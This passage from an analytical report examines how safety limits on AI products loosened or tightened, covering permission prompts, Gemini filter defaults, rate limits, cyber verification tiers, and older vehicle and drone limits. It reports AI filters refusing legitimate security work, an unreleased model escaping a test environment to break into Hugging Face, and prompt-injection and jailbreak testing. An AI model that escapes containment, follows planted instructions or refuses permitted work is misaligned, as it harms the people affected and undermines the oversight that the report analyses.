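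Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Those who adopted a new safety feature early may have been more careful, or may have kept it away from their most delicate work. But auto mode sessions were probably longer and included more actions, giving the agent more chances to do harm, which would make the gap more impressive. In many manual sessions, broad standing rules had probably already turned off most of the prompts. The comparison is therefore a fair test of prompts as people used them, but it is poor evidence of how well prompts work when somebody reads them.

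Anthropic's August announcement also includes a test of auto mode that provides little evidence of how well it works. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of its 720 attempts worked against three Claude models in auto mode. But with all prompts and checks off, only about one attempt in a thousand worked against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, it could add almost no protection.

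The claim that auto mode users complete about 25% more code changes has the same weakness as the evidence from the flagged sessions, because keen and productive programmers may have been the first to adopt auto mode. The claim does show that Anthropic was selling agents that customers could leave running for hours, and permission prompts interfered with that.

### Whether users defeated the limit or a better one replaced it

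The figures fit the view that users' habit of skipping permission prompts led to a looser limit. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. Five months later, auto mode, which rarely asks for permission, became the default for everyone who had not chosen another setting, including careful users. Competition also favored fewer prompts. OpenAI released Auto-review within weeks of Anthropic's preview, and it stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than Codex's manual mode. In one sample of 10,000 actions, manual mode would have interrupted the user 720 times, while Auto-review did so three times.

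But Anthropic replaced the prompt with a check that stopped far more of the dangerous commands in the experiment than people did, whereas the theory of competitive loosening would suggest simply removing the prompt. Even allowing for the weaknesses of that experiment and of the flagged sessions, auto mode is probably safer for the typical user. Carmakers did something similar when they added steering help to lane warnings.

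Both accounts are partly right. User behaviour explains why Anthropic abandoned the prompt, since the company would have had little reason to replace it if people had been reading it. The change removed the requirement that a person decide, but it didn't necessarily weaken the protection, because the prompt had stopped protecting most people well before August.

The comparison of block rates leaves out some of the value of that requirement. Prompts keep users informed about what the agent is doing. Inattentive people also miss different things, while a classifier tends to make the same mistake for everybody, so an attacker can reuse wording that gets past it on thousands of users. Trębacz and colleagues add that such a classifier offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model could make its requests look innocent. Anthropic still advises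 people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

The share of sessions started in bypass mode since August is missing, and it would help settle how well the new default works. A drop to well below 25% would mean that auto mode has won back people who had abandoned the old limit. If the share has barely changed, the new default has mostly affected people who were still answering prompts, and the least cautious users work as they did before.

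### How Google's filters came to be off by default

Google changed the default filters for Gemini more, as successive versions of its developer documentation show. Nobody outside the company can measure the effect of most of that change.

| Date | Default for the four adjustable filters |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Block anything with a medium or high probability of harm |
| September 2024 | Filters not applied for two new models |
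| November 2025 | Block nothing for newer stable models, medium and above for the rest |
| June 2026, cloud service | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models |
| October 2026 | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models |

The turning point came on 24 September 2024, when Google announced in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) that it would leave the filters off "so that developers can determine the configuration best suited for their use case". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog and called it "a welcome change". According to Maginative's *Google's New Gemini AI Models are Faster, Cheaper, and More Powerful*, Google was responding to feedback from developers. The same announcement more than halved the price of one model and raised the rate limits, so Google was plainly trying to win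 customers. Because these changes came together, it is impossible to tell how much the filters mattered to those customers.

Developers could already loosen most of the filters before this change, so the stated reason, developer choice, explains less than it seems to. The change affected developers who made no choice. Until September 2024, someone who built an app without opening the safety settings got filters that blocked a good deal. Someone who does so today gets none of the adjustable filters, so people who use carelessly built apps have lost the protection the old defaults gave them.

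Google applied the new default only to new models, so developers who upgraded lost the filters, perhaps without noticing. In November 2025, Google's documentation stated that the settings blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe by default, but further down the same page it stated that newer stable models blocked nothing by default. A developer who read only the first statement could have launched an unfiltered app believing it was filtered.

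On Google's cloud service, "block none" and "off" both let all text through, but only "block none" sends the developer the classifier's ratings, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Developers who keep the default, "off", therefore don't see the ratings that might persuade them to change it.

By October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* gave a different reason for the default: "Due to the model's inherent safety, additional filters are Off by default." Companies train their models to decline harmful requests, and developers can't switch that training off with a setting. If the training works well, the filters would mostly block harmless text that resembles harmful text, such as dialogue for a violent video game. On this account, Google, much like Anthropic, dropped a crude check because a better one had made it unnecessary.

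The argument is plausible, but Google's documentation includes no measurements to support it. Filters are most useful when the model's training fails, for instance because a user has found wording that gets around that training. Google has since added an adjustable filter for that kind of prompt, but its stated default is also off. Google also doesn't appear to have published how many developers switched the filters off before 2024 or have switched them on since. Without such figures, we can tell that the filters are no longer on by default, but not whether users of Gemini apps see more harmful material as a result.

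Google kept some protections fixed throughout. In all three versions of its developer documentation, from July 2024, November 2025 and October 2026, it stated that it always blocks content that endangers children and that developers cannot adjust this. Its cloud service also has a fixed filter for sensitive personal information. Hardly any legitimate business wants the material these protections block, and the law often forbids it, so Google loses few customers by keeping them. The filters that Google loosened were the adjustable ones, which covered material that many paying developers wanted.

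### Why rate limits have lasted

Developers who build on a model usually face a per-minute rate limit. In September 2024, for example, Google raised the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 requests per minute for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 360 to 1,000 for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Subscribers to a chatbot or coding agent more often get an allowance that covers several hours or a week.

A usage limit that refills over time restrains sudden bursts but leaves steady work mostly unaffected. Claude Code used to cap each interactive session at 200 web searches. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced this cap with a budget that refills by 100 searches an hour. If the budget still starts at 200, a ten-hour session can now make up to 1,200 searches, as long as they are spread out.

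The best-known dispute over a rate limit began in July 2025, when Anthropic announced that Claude subscribers would have weekly limits from 28 August, in addition to an existing limit that reset every five hours. Anthropic blamed people who ran Claude Code around the clock and others who shared or resold their accounts, and it expected the weekly limits to affect less than 5% of subscribers. Many subscribers complained online, including some who paid $200 a month for the most expensive plan, and some said they would cancel.

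Complaints like these don't measure how many people left. Users who never reached the limit had no reason to post, and some who threatened to cancel presumably stayed. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published cancellation figures. But if its estimate was right, the complaints came from a small minority of unusually heavy users, who were also the most expensive to serve, so losing some of them may have saved the company money.

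Rate limits were still in place in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's October changelog refers to a "5-hour limit" and describes features that help subscribers plan around it. Claude Code warns them when reopening an old conversation would use a noticeable part of their allowance, and its VS Code panel shows when the allowance resets and includes a link for buying more.

Rate limits were easier to keep in place than permission prompts. The prompts interrupted every user many times a day, and any user could switch them off. The weekly limit affected few people, they had no setting to remove it, and it saved Anthropic money.

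But rationing can undermine a safety limit. Each check by auto mode's classifier uses computing power, and until August 2026 Anthropic charged customers for it, which gave them a reason besides annoyance to turn the checks off. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer asked whether Codex's reviewer counted against paid usage and whether it could be disabled. Someone replied that anyone who found the cost too high could turn it off and go back to approving actions by hand. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier, so they no longer had this reason to turn it off.

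### Can a limit that customers pay to raise serve safety?

How much harm a rate limit prevents depends on whether the harm grows with the number of requests.

Imagine a fraudster who needs one request for each scam email, and a provider that takes 12 hours to notice the abuse and close the account. The number of emails that the fraudster can produce is

emails before the account closes = requests per hour × hours until detection

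In an invented example, a free plan allows 40 requests every five hours, or eight an hour, and a fraudster produces 96 emails before the provider detects the abuse. A paid plan with 20 times the allowance would let them produce 1,920. The free plan's limit prevents a lot of fraud, and detecting abuse twice as fast would halve the total on either plan. But the fraudster can get round the limit by paying or by opening 20 free accounts, so it deters only people whose scam would earn less than the subscription costs or who can't easily open more accounts. Like the obstacles that Ayres studied, a price separates people only by how much they want to exceed the limit.

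Requiring payment does help safety indirectly. A customer with a credit card is easier to trace and ban than one with a throwaway email address, and a provider could monitor its highest tiers more closely because they have fewer customers. The safety then comes from the tracing and monitoring, and the price only gets people to identify themselves.

A rate limit can't prevent harm that takes a single request. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer, and even the smallest free allowance covers that. Only a limit on content, or on who may ask, can prevent this kind of harm.

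Rate limits are better suited to the mistakes of AI agents, which can repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone looks. A limit that lifts when somebody pays would do little here, because the owner of a runaway agent may have a generous plan, but one that lifts when a person checks on the agent could do more. In Claude's desktop app, a coding session can send messages to the user's other sessions, but after a certain number it has to wait until the user types something, whatever their subscription. In November 2026 Anthropic raised that number from 10 to 20.

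Big customers could apparently once pay to avoid Google's content filters. When Google changed the default in 2024, a developer on its forum, in *Has anyone tried Gemini 1.5 pro 002 yet?*, welcomed the news on behalf of people who didn't want to "pay thousands in billings, or submit exception requests" to get around a poor filter. This is only one person's description, but it fits Google Cloud's documentation, which still listed "block none" as a restricted setting in June 2026. Large bills are a crude test of good intentions, but they do mean that the provider knows the customer's name and address and that the customer has a business to lose.

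## Case reports: AI abilities reserved for verified users

Because a usage ceiling can't prevent harm that takes only one request, AI providers have begun to check who customers are and what they want to do before allowing the riskiest uses. They have gone furthest in cybersecurity, where Anthropic and OpenAI block the general public from using much of what their strongest models can do, but unlock it for a few customers who apply and pass a check.

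These programmes are less than a year old, and most of the evidence about them comes from company rules, news reports and individual complaints. It can show how a limit held or failed in one case, but it seldom shows how often limits hold or fail.

### Why the same request can serve defence or attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an intruder could use, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw. Defenders need exploits too. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. An attacker may have no way to reach the flaw in practice, or it may matter only in a rare configuration. Once engineers have written a repair, they can use the same exploit to test it. But anyone else with the exploit can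 break into systems that don't have the repair yet.

The wording of a request rarely reveals which of these people wrote it. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test systems they own. But a filter can't determine who owns a system, only whether the request looks like an attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* gives an example in which a user asks for a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw in React, a tool for building websites. With the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, the user sees either a warning about possible cybersecurity risk, with a link to the verification programme, or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner that checks whether a site runs an affected version. The scanner is useful to a defender but doesn't prove that the site is open to attack.

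Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". Everyone can still use these models to review code and fix known problems. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, the service had an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer some risky questions about security or biology instead of refusing them (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

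### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which raised fears that attackers could use AI to break into software before developers had secured it. Anthropic gave Mythos only to organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. A second programme gave vetted security teams looser filters on less capable models. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two into a programme with three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

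| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Test attacks on power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Up to 25 |

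All three tiers include Mythos, so a freelance researcher with Defense Access can use the same model as a team that tests power grids. The tiers differ in what the filters let through. Every tier still prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns approved customers that the filters may sometimes block work that their tier allows.

Applicants have to prove more at each level. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, it must provide evidence of competence in this work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and attest that it runs background checks on staff. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

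Anthropic can still refuse a genuine security firm. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page lists possible reasons, including that the firm's main business is outside defence or that its legal environment could let someone force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Reviewers have so far rated more than 33,000 as critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher because it surveyed only some partners. These figures are good evidence that vetted defenders make heavy use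 of the model. They don't show how many flaws the owners repaired, how many more flaws people would have found with open access, or whether the filters kept attackers from finding the same flaws.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI launched its programme as Trusted Access for Cyber and now runs it as part of Daybreak, a set of security products. Unlike Anthropic, which mainly varies the work it allows, OpenAI also varies the models. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on several models for work such as malware analysis and checking software fixes. Daybreak Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and includes models built for security work. The most advanced of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

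Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the ordinary safeguards still apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer general model, unless the organisation has Red. A defender with Blue therefore can't rely on having the same reduction in refusals when a better model comes out.

OpenAI also keeps the limit on by default for people it has approved. An administrator must first give staff access, and each staff member must then turn on a switch in Codex before the model refuses less. Someone approved for one dangerous task therefore does their other work with the usual filters unless they choose otherwise.

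OpenAI says that neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees approval, so this limit is for safety and not for rationing use. Payment can still affect access. Anthropic's programme excludes users on the free plan. In a forum post, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a member of OpenAI's programme reported that the company removed their access when their paid plan lapsed, and that they could not get through verification after subscribing again.

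### What applicants give up

Individuals who apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber must go through a government ID check and identity screening. From September 2026, they also had to protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey, which proves that the person signing in has a particular physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Existing individual users had until 1 October to meet the account-security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. The passkey makes it harder for criminals to get round the identity check by stealing an approved account.

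Applicants also give up some confidentiality. Many businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which an AI provider keeps none of their requests or its answers. Anthropic's cyber programme requires retention by default so that the company can look for misuse. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Automated systems check the retained data first, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, but the cyber programme also requires that people can review what those systems flag.

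A security team has unusually good reasons to object to having its requests recorded, because they may describe unfixed flaws in its own product. Antipov notes that an undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. If the records leaked, criminals would know where to attack.

*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's planned solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as a combination of zero data retention and automated monitoring. The customer stores the data in its own systems, and Anthropic's software checks it there. Until the system is generally available, only organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can join the programme without data retention. OpenAI's programme doesn't include zero data retention by default either.

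### Complaints about blocked work

Security professionals told the news site TechCrunch in July 2026 that filters were obstructing legitimate work, according to Antipov's summary. An employee of a smartphone component maker reported that a model stopped as soon as it recognised a security task, which made it almost useless for finding flaws. Verification didn't always help, and the same request could get a detailed answer one day, a cut-down version another day and a refusal on a third. Some of this inconsistency is hard to avoid, because models vary their answers and a borderline request can fall on either side of a classifier's threshold. But teams can't plan their work around a tool if they don't know whether it will refuse a task it has done before.

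Other researchers barely noticed the filters. They used AI to explain unfamiliar code or write small tools, and looked for the flaws themselves. The interviews suggest that the burden depends heavily on the job, but they don't establish how many professionals fall into each group, because they covered only a handful of people chosen by a journalist.

In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), ./techtipsy, an engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they worked on. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped it from finishing the job. The engineer refused to apply for an exemption because of the wait, the ID check and the data retention. Cornelißen notes that the post received more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, which suggests that many readers sympathised. However, it is one person's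 account, and the engineer didn't name the model. It also isn't clear that verification would have been slow, since Anthropic's target for Defense Access is now two days.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic verified them instantly, while OpenAI rejected them even though they had passed its outside ID check. OpenAI's support staff reportedly could not pass the case to anyone who could fix it. The rejection may have been a software fault, as the researcher suspected, but the effect on the person rejected is much the same. A programme that lifts a hard cap therefore needs a working appeal process as well as sensible rules.

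Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. This overall rate doesn't measure how often particular groups of customers are blocked. If one customer in twenty worked on security and everyone had the same number of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of those customers' sessions and the overall rate would still be 5%.

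Neither company appears to have published how many people applied to its programme, how many it rejected, or how many customers left because of refusals. Anthropic says only that Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target "because of high demand", which could mean many applicants or too few reviewers. Rejection rates for individuals and small firms would be particularly useful, as would the share of permitted requests that the filters still block for approved users.

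### Moving to open-weight models

Customers who can't get approval, or don't want to apply, can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without an identity check or a provider monitoring their requests. The engineer who wrote the blog post finished the job with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model hosted by a European company. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told TechCrunch that restrictions were pushing law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open-weight models.

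In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*. When Hugging Face's team investigated, the commercial models it consulted couldn't tell the attack from the investigation, according to Forkast. The team switched to GLM 5.2 and ran it on its own machines. Defense Access now covers this kind of incident response, but even a two-day review is too slow for a company that applies during a break-in, so defenders would have to get approval in advance.

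Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". Filters can also hold attackers back if they force them onto weaker models, so Talos goes too far when it says that attackers avoid the penalty. Lawfare judged around the middle of 2026 that attackers couldn't simply tell an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, though experts were already using such models to speed up attacks.

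Looser filters wouldn't bring back work that users want to keep off other companies' computers. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, which trades in undisclosed software flaws, said his colleagues use commercial models mostly to work out how existing software functions. He said they prefer local models for finding flaws and writing exploits, so that the material stays in-house.

A simple calculation shows how open-weight models affect the value of a limit:

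net harm prevented = (H_best − H_open) − D

Here H_best is the damage attackers could do with the provider's best model if it had no limit, H_open is the damage they can do anyway with the best unrestricted alternative, and D is the damage the limit causes by hampering defenders. Suppose, using invented figures, that H_best is 100 and H_open is 70. If the provider blocks everybody and D is 50, the limit has a net benefit of −20, so it does more harm than good. If verification lets most defenders through and cuts D to 10, the net benefit is +20. But if open-weight models improve until H_open reaches 95, the same verification programme has a net benefit of −5.

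The calculation optimistically assumes that no attacker gets through verification. It also leaves out a benefit of hosted models, which is that the provider can spot misuse and close the account. Even so, it suggests that these limits will stop being worth having unless they become less of a burden on defenders as open-weight models catch up.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, by contrast, the US government made a limit much stricter. Anthropic had just released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strict filters, while Mythos 5 was for selected users and had fewer. On 12 June, the government used export controls, which restrict the technology foreigners may receive, to bar all foreign nationals from both versions. The order took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's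 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality as people signed in.

The government cited national security and feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards. Anthropic believed that the order arose from research into one jailbreaking technique, and said the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In a statement at the end of June, Anthropic (2026) named eight other models that could produce the same result, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the order removed very little risk, since all eight stayed available, but Anthropic had an interest in saying so because its own product was offline.

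Two days after the order, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift it, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026). They included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, head of the security company Sophos. They argued that defenders were losing their best tools while adversaries advanced, and that other models could do similar work. They also asked for an open and scientific process for judging such risks in future. Many signatories ran or worked for companies that could use these models, which gave them a commercial interest but also direct knowledge of what the models could do.

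The restrictions ended in stages. By 27 June, the government had allowed Mythos 5 to return to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after nineteen days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, although the company maintained that the technique allowed only routine defensive work. Some users complained that Fable 5 was more restricted than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

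Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. It proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to go public and that a government that might turn off its models at any time would be a serious problem for it. The experts got the first thing they asked for, but Anthropic and the government had been in talks throughout, so it is impossible to tell whether their letter made any difference.

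The episode shows that outside pressure can tighten a safety limit as well as loosen it. Customers and competitors push for looser limits, but a government that thinks a limit is too weak can exert more pressure than either. The episode also gave Anthropic a practical reason to know its customers better, because a company that can verify nationality could obey a similar order without cutting off everyone.

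### How rivals' choices affect the limits

The two-firm game predicts that companies without a common rule will loosen their limits. Makers of open-weight models seem especially likely to, because they compete on freedom from restrictions. But in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to reduce misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

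The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, though no customer had asked it to. The released model was still far more capable at hacking than its predecessor, and an attacker choosing between the two would pick the newer one. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and cannot recall them.

Leaving knowledge out of a model works differently from a filter, because Moonshot's users have no setting to change or programme to apply to, and defenders lose the ability along with attackers. But people who download a model can generally modify it, including by removing its protections or teaching it more. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that a developer's safety tests apply only to the version it released, because others can alter and republish the model without telling anyone.

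Two American companies have written safety rules that let them change their safeguards in response to what rivals release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, if a rival's unprotected model already posed a serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that doing so would add little to that risk. It would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Both companies have since revised their rules, so the current terms may differ.

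Clauses like these openly acknowledge competitive pressure, and their conditions make it harder for a company to use a rival as an excuse to loosen its limits. They also make each company's limits depend on the least careful serious competitor. The threat of retaliation can restrain two similar companies, but it does little to deter a developer that gives its models away and doesn't mind if OpenAI loosens its filters.

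### Proposals for matching access to capability

Toh and Jain want public bodies, rather than developers, to run the tiers. The first tier, for learning, would offer deliberately modest models that anyone could download and use anonymously. The second, for research and business, would require users to register and, as models became more capable, to prove their identity. The third would cover the most powerful systems. Only vetted organisations could use these, for recorded purposes, and nobody could download them.

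To place a system, they would rate it in four ways: how capable it is, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and what its developer offers it for. The highest rating decides:

tier = max(capability, independence, consequences, intended use)

A tutoring program built on a frontier model would land in the third tier whatever its purpose. This stops developers from avoiding the tier's limits by labelling a dangerous system as educational, but it can also restrict systems more than necessary. If each of the four ratings were too high for 10% of systems, and the errors were independent, about 34% of systems would have at least one such error, and many of them could end up in a stricter tier than they needed. The scheme would also be stricter than current practice in at least one respect, because the third tier is open only to organisations, while a lone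 researcher can use Mythos today by showing Anthropic an ID.

A related idea, often called differential access, is to give defenders better tools than attackers can get. Its supporters argue that restrictions can't keep powerful AI from determined attackers forever, since they might steal a model, build their own or use an open-weight one, and that withholding the same abilities from defenders leaves the defenders exposed. They therefore want developers to release low-risk abilities widely and give riskier ones first to the defenders that most other people depend on, such as those who maintain widely used software.

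On this view, the developer should help defenders as well as give them access. Anthropic moved in this direction in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, which announced $35 million in credits for people who secure open-source software. However, the defenders who matter most cannot always keep a dangerous tool safe. A hospital, for example, may have one overworked technician and no means of meeting Anthropic's security requirements.

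### Objections to verified access

One objection is that private companies decide who gets strong cyber defenses. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity, because access to their models now gives a security company an advantage that used to come from talent and data. Both also sell their own security products. Anthropic's Claude Security runs on Mythos, but other companies need Anthropic's approval to build security products on the same model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model instructions. Caution is enough to explain this rule, since such a product could give strangers access to the model's abilities. But a company that vets its own competitors has a conflict of interest, even if it has good reasons for its rules.

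Toh and Jain propose using public bodies, which would remove that conflict but could be clumsy or political. The US government's order in June cut off every user of two models overnight, and the government lifted it after talks with a single company. An independent evaluator with published criteria and a right of appeal would improve on both arrangements, but nobody has yet set one up for this purpose.

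Any gatekeeper makes privacy harder to protect. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that monitoring each request reveals much more about users than monitoring model training, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI while it is in use and found that companies already had the basic technology for 15 of them. But that technology is enough only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't too capable. Identity checks and monitoring therefore collect the most information about honest customers and are least effective against sophisticated attackers. The strongest reason to use them is to stop the large group in between, people with bad intentions and modest skills who won't risk showing a passport.

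Verification requirements are harder for small teams to meet than for large ones. A bank already has background checks and managed devices, while a two-person testing firm would have to introduce them. Small firms without the usual industry credentials can still apply to Anthropic, but they need a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about their services, and a document such as a client reference from the past year. A self-employed tester who works alone can't get Red Team Access, however experienced, and OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Daybreak Red.

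Anthropic also lets approved firms do security work for customers who don't have access, as long as the firm's staff operate the model and the customer sees only the finished result. A hospital could therefore benefit from Mythos without applying for access, if it can afford to hire an approved firm.

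## Case reports: vehicle and drone limits under political and commercial pressure

Disputes over AI limits are recent and many are unresolved, but disputes over vehicle limits go back to the 1970s, and we know the outcome of many of them. Governments and companies have withdrawn some limits, loosened others and kept a few for decades. The best-remembered cases are probably not typical, because a limit that nobody minds rarely makes the news, but they can still help show which kinds of pressure a limit survives.

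### The car that would not start

From the 1974 model year, most new American cars would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had let carmakers choose between this interlock and restraints that need no action from the occupant, such as airbags, and nearly all chose the interlock.

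Drivers hated the seat belt interlock. Its seat sensor could mistake a dog or a bag of groceries for an unbelted passenger, and a fault could keep a working car from starting and leave someone stranded. Many owners disconnected the system or kept the belt buckled behind them. Even so, the researcher Leon Robertson observed cars from the roadside and found that belt use was about twice as high in cars with the interlock as in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light.

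Congress ended the requirement in October 1974, about a year after the cars went on sale. It barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Congress lifted the restriction on buzzers in 2012, but NHTSA still may not require an interlock.

The seat-belt interlock raised belt use but failed politically. It affected every trip, even one across a car park, and drivers had no permitted way to bypass it. It was easy to attack as paternalism because it mainly protected the people it annoyed. It also enforced something the law did not, since no state required adults to wear a belt until New York passed the first such law in 1984. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), by contrast, is based on speed limits that drivers already have to obey.

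### California's speed-warning bill

In early 2024, state senator Scott Wiener proposed preventing new cars in California from going more than 10 mph over the speed limit. After objections, Wiener softened the bill, SB 961. The version the legislature passed required only that new cars, starting with the 2030 model year, give a brief light and sound each time a driver went more than 10 mph over the limit. Carmakers still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

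In his veto message, Newsom objected that vehicle safety standards are a federal matter, that a separate California rule would create a patchwork of regulations, and that NHTSA was already studying the technology. He did not argue that the warnings would fail or that they would restrict drivers' freedom. Governors don't always give their main reason for a veto, but if these were his real reasons, softening the bill could not have saved it, because a gentler warning would still have been a separate California rule.

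No driver ever used the system, so irritation from daily use can't explain the veto. The bill's opponents needed to persuade only one person, and the rule had not yet produced any evidence or any satisfied users.

### The American truck limiter

Most heavy trucks in the United States have engine software that can cap their speed, and many large trucking companies use it to save fuel. In 2016, NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration proposed requiring a cap on new vehicles over 26,000 pounds (about 11.8 tonnes). They considered caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph. They estimated that a 60 mph cap would save 162 to 498 lives a year, and a 68 mph cap 27 to 96.

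The industry was divided. The American Trucking Associations, which represents many large firms, had asked for a limiter rule in 2006. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, fought the proposal and argued that trucks moving slower than the cars around them would cause crashes.

Money helps explain the split. Federal rules allow a trucker to drive up to 11 hours in a shift, which is 825 miles at a steady 75 mph and 715 at 65 mph. A trucker paid by the mile would therefore earn about 13% less at the lower speed. A large firm that already caps its trucks at 65 mph would lose nothing, and the rule would take away its smaller rivals' speed advantage. So some companies will support a limit if it also binds their competitors.

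The agencies never agreed on a maximum speed. The trucking regulator revived the idea in 2022 and received more than 15,000 comments, many hostile. The two agencies withdrew the proposal in July 2025, a few weeks after the government announced the withdrawal as part of a package to help truckers. They cited gaps in the data and uncertainty about costs and benefits. The uncertainty was real, since the upper estimates of lives saved were at least three times the lower ones. But Ontario and Quebec have required a cap of 105 km/h (65 mph) on heavy trucks since 2009, so American officials could have studied the results there.

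### DJI's no-fly zones

For years DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, used satellite positioning to keep its drones out of sensitive places such as airports and prisons. Pilots with permission to fly there could apply to DJI to unlock the zone. American law did not require the restrictions or the unlocking process.

In January 2025, DJI stopped blocking drone flights in restricted zones in the United States. Its app now shows zones based on Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data and warns pilots who approach one, but they can dismiss the warning. DJI had already made a similar change in parts of Europe.

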